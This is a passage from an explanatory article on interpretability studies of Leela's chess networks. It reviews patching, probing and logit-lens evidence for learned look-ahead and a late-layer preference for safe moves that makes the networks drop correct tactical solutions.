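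Both p.b. and Jenner doubted that this would settle the question, and p.b. admitted that the result would probably be hard to interpret. Jenner expected Leela's network to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search. For example, it already has information about how pieces move and which squares they attack. Fast learning would therefore be compatible with either search or pattern recognition.

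In the earlier discussion, p.b. had described a thought experiment that tests look-ahead more directly. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one tactical motif from the mate-prediction examples but keep it in the move-choice examples. The trained network would still play the right moves. If it could look ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and predict the mate, but if it relied on patterns, it would miss the mate because it had never learned to connect that motif with one.

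Jenner thought the network would probably predict the mate correctly if the missing motif was very narrow, but he was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. A correct prediction would also be more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation, so even this experiment might not give a clear answer.

The experiment requires control over the training data, so researchers can't run it on an already trained Leela network. Mészáros and colleagues had that control, but they withheld unusual sets of pieces rather than a tactic.

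## Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network's moves alone can't show whether it looks ahead, so Jenner and colleagues examined the activations of Leela's T82 network. They tested whether T82 represents future moves and whether its choice of current move depends on those representations.

### The network and where to look

T82 has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. It keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention entry, a number that sets how much information flows from one square to the other. This makes 4,096 entries per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

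The score that T82's policy output gives a move depends only on the final activations of two squares, the piece's starting square and its target square. For a knight move to g6, these are the knight's current square and g6. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that earlier layers also store information about later moves on those moves' starting and target squares. If they do, and White plans to follow the knight move with a rook move to h4, the activations on h4 should matter while the network is choosing the knight move.

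The original T82 network also receives earlier positions from the game, which would have been hard to invent for the altered positions in the experiments. The researchers therefore trained it a little further so that it no longer relied on this history. The retrained network solved puzzles as well as the original and played evenly against it.

### The 22,500 puzzles

Any signs of look-ahead should be clearest in positions where simple patterns fail, so Jenner and colleagues removed the easy puzzles from a set of 900,000 from Lichess. They discarded a puzzle if a tiny convolutional Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the moves that the player has to find.

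The researchers also required T82 to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50 percent, because when T82 solves a puzzle, they know which line to look for inside it. When it fails, it might have followed any of many wrong lines. Finally, the tiny network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50 percent, so that the third move of the line was predictable.

Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained after filtering. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent before. This mostly happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. For example, when the knight moves to g6 and Black's h-pawn takes it, the h-file opens for the rook to give mate on h4.

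### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a network's choice of move depends on the information held in one place. The researchers first run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position where the solution no longer works. They then rerun it on the puzzle, replacing the activations on one square, after one layer, with those from the altered position. If the right move becomes much less likely, the original activations held information the network needed.

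A crude alteration would disrupt almost everything, so a program tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece to an empty square. It kept those that reduced T82's probability for the right move to below 10 percent but hardly affected the tiny network's, then picked the one that changed the tiny network's policy least. In the g6 puzzle, the change is on h6, where a piece blocks the mate because it stands between the rook's target on h4 and Black's king on h8.

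The researchers measured effects in log-odds. For a probability p, this is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so 50 percent has log-odds of 0. Patching the target square of the 3rd move after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 13.

For comparison, the researchers found the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle.

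The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the g6 puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 dominates at the end. The early and late results follow from the set-up, since h6 is where the two positions differ and the policy output reads the knight move from g6, but the set-up doesn't require the information to pass through h4.

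### Attention heads that connect the moves

Information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if an attention head carries it to g6 or to the knight's starting square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, this head's largest attention entry was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

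The researchers then ablated this entry by setting it to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

This is a striking result for changing one number out of 1.5 million, but in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the effects the team found were often large, but absent in some puzzles. The team could explain many of the exceptions after looking at them, though he accepted that this might not convince others.

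Other heads seem to compute the effects of a future move. The researchers inspected attention patterns and identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that mostly connect squares a bishop's move apart, and 29 that do so for rook moves. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack.

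To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move and blocked information leaving that move's target square, except to the piece's starting square. The exception let the network still register that the move was possible. They used only puzzles whose lines continue after the 3rd move, so that the move had further consequences to work out. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

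### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the 3rd move from T82's activations. Its design copies the way L12H12 compares squares. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

apart from a learned constant. Here h_y is the list of activations on square y, and h_t is the list for the first move's target. The matrices U and V, which training adjusts, each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the 3rd move's target, and a similar formula then predicts where the piece starts.

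The researchers trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it identified the target square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of T82 with random parameters, so the probe can't be finding the move without information from the trained network.

That comparison does not rule out that the probe computes part of the answer itself. A trained network may well mark every square from which a rook could give check, purely to describe the current position, and a probe could learn to pick h4 from those marks. A random network would not have them. Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, and that the interventions strengthen the case. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but so do other changes of the same size,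 and the team had no way to use the probe to make the network switch to a different plan.

Other researchers have reproduced the main findings. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used the same filters to select 23,601 puzzles, and its probe reached 90 percent accuracy. It found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, in puzzles where the right move appears in the middle layers but T82 doesn't play it.

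### Selected puzzles and the missing reply

The experiments show that T82's choice depends on information about a move it has not yet played, but not how often this happens in ordinary games. In a forum post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. Before the team removed the puzzles that the tiny network could solve, the results were noisy and the effects often small.

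Even within the selected puzzles, the findings depend on sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues repeated every test on the 17 percent of puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares. The effects were generally much weaker. The result for L12H12 reversed, and the single entry mattered less than the head's other 4,095 entries combined. The head may do something else in these positions.

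The largest gap in the evidence concerns the opponent's reply, which is the second move in the line. A player who follows a line has to consider this reply, but patching its target square had no comparable effect. In most puzzles the first and second moves share a target square, so the reply's role is hard to separate. In puzzles where the two squares differ, the second move's target was no more important than ordinary squares.

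Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since their filter selected for obvious replies. Hiding the opponent's best reply may also not make the first move look worse. If the network had no information that Black can take the knight on g6, it would still rate the knight move just as highly. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the tests couldn't have detected much consideration of replies even if the network were doing it.

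The objection that T82 has learned patterns spanning several moves is also unresolved, because such a pattern would need to include whether the rook can safely reach h4. The heads that follow piece movements are the best evidence against a purely specialised pattern. They seem to compute what a piece would do on a square it does not yet occupy, and the network uses them in many kinds of position.

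### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Cruz extended the tests to the 5th and 7th moves of a line. The phrase "up to seven moves ahead" in the paper's summary refers to half-moves, so the 7th is the player's own fourth move.

Patching the 5th move's target square had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle, but the effects for the 7th move were small and varied a lot. In one common type of seven-move puzzle, a probe predicted the 7th move's target square only slightly better from T82 than from a random network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

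Leela's BT4 network solves more than half of mate-in-five puzzles, in which checkmate comes on the 9th half-move. If BT4's look-ahead has a limit similar to T82's, it must often choose the first move without representing the final mate, perhaps by following the line part of the way and recognising a promising position.

The effects depend strongly on where the pieces land. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square and found the same order for the 3rd and 5th moves:

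| Last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the final target square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | Weak |

Different heads also matter in different puzzles. L12H12 is most important when the opponent takes a sacrificed piece and the line ends in mate. L12H17, in the same layer, is more active in longer lines without a mate. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head stands out.

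This specialisation is more consistent with a collection of tactical mechanisms than with one general procedure for following any line. But the mechanisms can operate at different points in a line. L12H12 responds similarly to a capture and follow-up whether they are the first three moves or the 3rd to 5th. A few kinds of puzzle are exceptions, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

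In some puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's target square straight to the 1st move's target square. A program searching step by step would pass a result back from the 5th move to the 3rd and then to the 1st. This is only a hint that the network takes shortcuts, because earlier layers may still have connected the moves one at a time.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that raising Maia-3's target rating shifts the computation behind the solution move to deeper layers by about the same amount for mates in one, two and three. If each further move needed its own layer, the shift might have been larger for longer mates. However, the study measured only the shift, not how many layers each mate requires.

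Cruz also found that probes could predict the opponent's replies (the 2nd and 4th moves of the line) with high accuracy, although patching the target squares of those moves had no clear effect. T82's activations therefore contain information about the replies, but nobody has shown by patching that the network uses this information to choose its move.

### Evidence that the network compares lines

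Cruz tested whether T82 compares lines, as internal search requires. He looked for positions in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and strongly favors one continuation after each. The target squares had to be different, and the solution could not end in checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. The published charts cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

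In puzzles with two candidate lines, A and B, patching the target square of line B's 3rd move often made the network more likely to choose line A's first move, and patching the target square of line A's 3rd move often made it more likely to choose line B's. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line. Since a Lichess puzzle has only one winning first move, the network was mostly choosing between a right move and a wrong one in this test.

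Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result does suggest that each first move's score depends on its own follow-up. But damaging one move's line would raise the other move's probability even if the two lines never interacted, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose move A has 50 percent, move B has 40 percent, and the rest have 10. If patching lowers B's score by 1, B's weight falls from 40 to about 15. The network then rescales the probabilities, and A rises to 67 percent even though its score hasn't changed.

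This could still count as a simple internal search, in which the network follows several lines in parallel and plays the one with the best score. Such a search would compare only the player's own options, whereas a full search also compares the opponent's defences and judges each first move by the strongest defence against it. Neither study tested whether the network compares defences, and the requirement for one obvious reply excludes most positions where doing so would matter.

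Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that comes closer to showing that the network compares lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, the team disrupted the information about one of them, and the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they disrupted both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is what should happen if the network takes the better of two lines. The team found no reliable way to collect many such positions, so the result remains anecdotal. In the forum post, Jenner wrote that he strongly suspected T82 sometimes compares lines, but that the paper does not show it.

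### Parallel pathways in BT4

Lin and colleagues studied the newer BT4 network more broadly. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained simpler components to imitate each part of every layer. These components use a large dictionary of "features", of which only 30 can be active on a square at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "my queen or rook can give mate here". The imitation is imperfect, and some features remain unexplained.

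To find out how BT4 chooses a move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and link those that affect one another to form a map they call a reasoning pathway.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples is the knight move to g6. The pathway includes a group of features on h4 that represent an attack by the rook, and a feature in the last layer that carries this information to g6. It also represents Black's h7 pawn guarding g6, which is the basis of Black's reply. They therefore found the same connection between h4 and g6 using a different method and a different Leela network. However, this is one position, which they chose as an illustration.

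Another experiment gives direct evidence that a possible recapture affects BT4's choice of move. In the position where White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, a black knight on g7 stops Black's rook from defending h7. When the researchers copied the feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. However, checking whether a square is defended takes far less computation than calculating a sequence of moves.

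Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves in many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. They measured overlap as the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in at least one. The last column gives the approximate number of shared features.

| Positions | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.1% | 13 |
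| First choice far ahead of the second | 1.6% | 3 |
| First two choices close together | 8.4% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways also had little influence on each other. In positions with a clear first choice, removing one feature changed other features in the same pathway by 67 percent on average, but changed features in the other move's pathway by only 2 percent.

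BT4 seems to assess its candidate moves largely separately and compare them only at the end, which the researchers describe as parallel reasoning. This agrees with the independent lines in T82. The output design encourages this separation, since the network calculates each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends, though moves that start on the same square share more features. Parallel pathways are compatible with a small search over several lines, but a network that recognised a separate pattern for each move would also produce them.

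### Whether the findings apply to DeepMind's network

Jenner and colleagues mention DeepMind's network only briefly. Because it resembles T82 in architecture and strength, they say their findings "suggest the possibility" that it also learned look-ahead or search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* is similarly cautious and describes the networks as similar in architecture but trained differently.

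DeepMind's network is substantially similar to T82. It has 16 layers to T82's 15, all its tokens can exchange information in both directions, and the two were level in the DeepMind tournament. If look-ahead helps a network of this size solve hard puzzles, both could have learned it in training. However, two networks can be equally strong without using the same method. DeepMind's has more than twice as many parameters and may have reached T82's level by learning more patterns.

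Three differences weaken the comparison. Leela's policy learns from a search's visit counts for all the moves in a position, while DeepMind's network learns one percentage for one move. Leela's input lists which squares a piece could reach from each square, which may make heads that follow piece movements easier to learn. DeepMind's network has to learn this from the labels. Leela's output also favors storing information about a move on its target square. DeepMind's network has no such output, so it could store information about a future rook move somewhere other than h4.

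In addition, the program outside the action-value network compares the moves. The network itself has to recognise whether any defence refutes a move, and the studies of Leela offer the least evidence for this part of search.

No one appears to have published a test for look-ahead on the weights DeepMind released with ChessBench. In the closest study, Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270M network for human strategic ideas, such as knight outposts, not for future moves.

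Such a test should be practical, because 64 of the network's 77 tokens for the position describe squares of the board, and researchers could patch them much as they did in Leela. In the g6 puzzle, they would have the network score the knight move, replace the activations on h4, and measure how far the estimated chance of winning falls compared with replacing those on other squares.

The action-value network would also allow a better test of whether a network accounts for the opponent's replies, because researchers can make it score any move, including a bad one. They could choose sacrifices that only one defence refutes and patch in activations from a position where that defence is impossible. If the network had accounted for the defence, the patch should raise its score for the sacrifice. Finding neither effect on the expected squares would be weak evidence against look-ahead, since the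 network might store the information on other tokens, such as the one for the proposed move.

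## Correct moves found in middle layers and then dropped

Leela's T82 network sometimes ranks the winning move first in its middle layers but then plays a different move. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) traces how the network's choice of move changes from layer to layer. The 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also investigates why the network drops correct moves.

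### The logit lens

The logit lens is a way to read a prediction from the middle of a transformer. Logits are the raw scores a network gives its possible outputs before it converts them to probabilities. T82's policy output normally computes these scores from the last layer's activations. The logit lens feeds it an earlier layer's activations instead, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

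Leaving out the later layers can work because each layer adds its results to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. Without the later layers' contributions, the activations are still in roughly the form that the output layer takes as input.

Leela's networks need an adjustment because they rescale the running total after every addition, whereas many language models leave it untouched. Each attention or feed-forward step in T82 has the form

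h_new = Norm(αh + f(h))

In this formula, h stands for the activations, f(h) is what the step computes, Norm rescales the result to a standard size, and α is a constant of about 2.34. Taking activations from an early layer straight to the output would skip all the later rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the whole network, but in every layer after the one they want to read, they set f(h) to zero and remove the constants the layer would add. Keeping the constants from the rescaling steps changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by only 2.7 percentage points at most.

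Like the policy output, the lens reads only the starting and target squares of each move, so it misses information that a middle layer holds on other squares.

### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues treated the read-out after each layer (numbered 0 to 14) as a separate player and held a tournament in which each pair played 400 games. They fixed the rating of Leela's policy network at 2292, its rating in the DeepMind tournament.

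| Move read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11. The last three layers then add 1,151 points, more than half of them from the final layer. The full network's expected score against the read-out from one layer earlier is about 97 percent. The read-outs also played as bots on Lichess, and the largest gains again came in the last three layers.

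The long plateau in strength doesn't fit a search in which each layer looks another half-move ahead and updates the best move so far, because strength should then rise throughout the network. The middle layers could still be calculating later moves and storing that information on squares that the policy output doesn't read for the current move. Strength starts to rise at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. The rise may therefore mark where the results of look-ahead reach the output, rather than where the network computes them.

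The network also does not simply become more confident in an early guess. If it did, its ranking of the moves would resemble the final ranking from early on, and its probabilities would concentrate on fewer moves with each layer. Sandmann and colleagues compared rankings in 10,000 positions from games between engines, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of moves in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

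Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The median is negative in the first layers and stays low until about layer 12, where it rises sharply. In GPT-2, an early language model, the median rises almost steadily across layers. The spread of T82's probabilities over the moves changes little with depth.

In one puzzle that T82 solves, the top-ranked move changes several times. In the solution, Black sacrifices a knight with check on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and a rook move to h6 gives mate. The knight move leads after layer 6 with 27 percent. After layers 9 and 10, the favourite is a queen check on g1 that only loses the queen. The knight move leads again after layer 11, the rook move leads after layer 12 with 52 percent, and the knight move returns to first place after layer 13. The rook move is the third half-move of the solution, so the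 network may briefly favour a move it represents for later in the line.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer solves it but the full network doesn't. The full network solved 88.6 percent of the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues. The published figures imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures, or 40 percent, were forgotten puzzles.

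To study more of them, the researchers searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles with filters like those that Jenner and colleagues used. The right first move had to be T82's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in its final output, and T82 had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent when it reached them. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

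In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The filters probably account for part of this, since they also selected mostly sacrifice puzzles in the earlier work on look-ahead. The first move of the solution is nearly always a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3 percent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

In one example, Black can force mate by giving up the queen for a piece on f1. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing by almost five pawns.

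| Move read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Most reversals are smaller than this one. In another forgotten puzzle, the winning queen sacrifice finishes with 35.99 percent and a pawn move with 36.12 percent. In most of the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already lost the lead before the final layer. It was still on top after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648, or 44 percent.

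### Early guesses and look-ahead

A correct move in an intermediate layer may be correct by chance. In the f1 example, the queen sacrifice already has 46 percent of the probability after layer 0, when the network has applied only one round of attention. Three other queen captures share nearly all the rest. The early layers seem to favour captures in general, and in this position one of those captures happens to win.

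Reading a move from every layer also gives the network many chances to be right at least once. Forgotten puzzles are defined by the correct move's rank, and a move can rank first because a layer lowers the scores of other moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* therefore avoids rank and measures when a move's own score reaches 75 percent of its final value.

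Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects were similar to those in solved puzzles but weaker. A probe predicted the target square of the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Patching that square lowered the log-odds of the right first move in most puzzles. In 86 percent of them, the drop was larger than 95 percent of those from patching random squares. So T82 usually represents the follow-up even when it plays a different first move.

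The researchers ran a stricter test of whether the intermediate layers needed this information to find the right move. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the single attention entry in L12H12 that links the two moves' target squares.

| Attention entries set to zero | Right move loses first place after layer 13 |
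|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of those heads | 7.5% |

L13H3, one of several other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, partly compensates for the loss of L12H12. In the controls, some correct moves led so narrowly that almost any disturbance removed them from first place. Even so, look-ahead was necessary for the correct choice in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher, because the same information can reach the first move's target square by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the correct move may have ranked first because of look-ahead through those routes or because of a good guess.

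### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that T82 has learned a general preference for safe moves, which overrides the tactical solution in the late layers. This preference would help in most positions, because giving up material for no visible gain is usually a mistake.

To measure it, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. These give separate scores for features such as king safety and threats against pieces. For each layer and each feature c, they calculated how much the layer's choice of moves would change the score on average:

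Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move raises the king-safety score by 20 and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives each move 50 percent has an average change of −10, while a layer that gives the quiet move 90 percent and the sacrifice 10 percent has an average change of +14.

In positions from ordinary engine games, the early and middle layers tend to favor moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The last few layers give more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift alone is weak evidence that the late layers override the earlier ones, because the late layers also produce far better moves, and better moves in ordinary positions would tend to be safer.

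The researchers tested the cause by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the activations during a forward pass. For each feature, they used only positions from engine games to calculate the direction that most increases the full network's preference for it. They pushed the activations on all 64 squares along that direction or against it. The most effective setting weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It applied the push after layer 13, at half the average size of the activations there.

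With this setting, the network solved about 92.4 percent of the 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6 percent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers then applied the same setting to the large collection of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed puzzles that appeared in both sets, the setting recovered 71.7 percent of the remaining 8,595. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

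Steering the network as early as layer 2 to favour exposing the enemy king reached 92.1 percent, but made it fail 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the later layers' override of the right move, not by helping the network find a better solution earlier.

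The steering results show that T82's output is too cautious for puzzles, but they are weaker evidence that steering restores solutions that look-ahead had found. The steered network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and these make up almost half of the 519 gains. Since puzzles usually reward forcing moves, a network that takes more risks will solve more of them for that reason alone. The copy of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles had the same advantage and played much worse in full games. Playing the steered network against the original would show whether it also plays worse in full games.

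The "threats" direction might simply mark captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that features more closely tied to such moves tended to work better for steering. But all four safety features worked better than this link predicts, though the one for the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

The safety explanation remains incomplete. Stockfish's terms describe the position immediately after one move and may not match any feature that T82 uses. Nobody has identified the attention heads or other components that carry out the override. Several other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers, also find the correct move in some puzzles and then drop it, but the steering and look-ahead tests on such puzzles cover only T82. Lin and colleagues offer some independent support, though from a single position. They traced BT4's failure to play a mate in one partly to features that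 overvalued defence around a pawn on g2.

### The training target

T82's policy learned to match the visit counts of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search would have favoured the safe move in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from T82's self-play training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 percent of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Training would therefore have pushed the policy towards the correct move if these positions had come up. The preference for safe moves must come from what the network learned in other positions, where such moves were more often correct.

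The probabilities after layer 13 were closer to this target than the final ones in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved puzzles. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final answer was right. The figures still show that the last layer's changes usually help on solved puzzles and usually hurt on forgotten ones.

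### Recovery through explicit search

With MCTS, Leela recovers nearly all the forgotten puzzles. The researchers compared the normal engine with an otherwise identical version that reads its policy after layer 13. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each version plays the correct first move. With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's top-ranked move.

| Search budget, in positions | Normal policy | Policy read after layer 13 |
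|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The final layer means more search is needed to find the solution, because MCTS gives fewer early visits to moves with a low policy probability. But the version without that layer does worse on solved puzzles, where it plays the right first move only 76.7 percent of the time with no search, though it reaches 98.6 percent with a search of eight positions.

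Search helps so quickly because the value output usually indicates a win once the right first move has been played. In the forgotten puzzles, the player's estimated winning chance averages 21.6 percent before that move and 75.6 percent after it. In the f1 example, the figures are 1.4 and 99.8 percent.

The low starting estimates might suggest that the network had not found the win. But the value output learned from the results of games, which depend on the moves the players choose. If it estimates results under the network's own policy, its estimate should be close to

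V(s) = Σ π(m) × V(position after m)

with all values from the same player's point of view. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6. The estimate is low largely because the policy gives the winning move only 16.9 percent on average. A low value therefore doesn't rule out look-ahead in the policy, which also weakens the argument from T82's low winning estimates in composed chess problems. It does count against the idea that T82 reaches a firm conclusion that it has a forced win and then ignores it.

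### Missed tactics as evidence about look-ahead

When a searchless network misses a tactic, it may have failed to represent the winning line, or it may have represented the line but given more weight to something else. The final move is the same either way, so puzzle accuracy can't set an upper limit on how far a network looks ahead. The drop in accuracy on longer mates may partly reflect a preference against sacrifices. BT4's self-play training mostly corrected mistakes where the right move already ranked second, which would also fit a network that had represented the right line but given more weight to another.

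For DeepMind's network, an equivalent test would track the predicted value of a winning sacrifice from layer to layer. If the value rose in the middle layers and fell at the end, that would suggest a similar override, but researchers would still need to patch the later moves of the line to tell whether the rise came from look-ahead. The network is trained on a separate score for each move, so it has no policy output in which a safe move can take probability from a sacrifice. It could still undervalue sacrifices, since most sacrifices in its training data would have had low scores.
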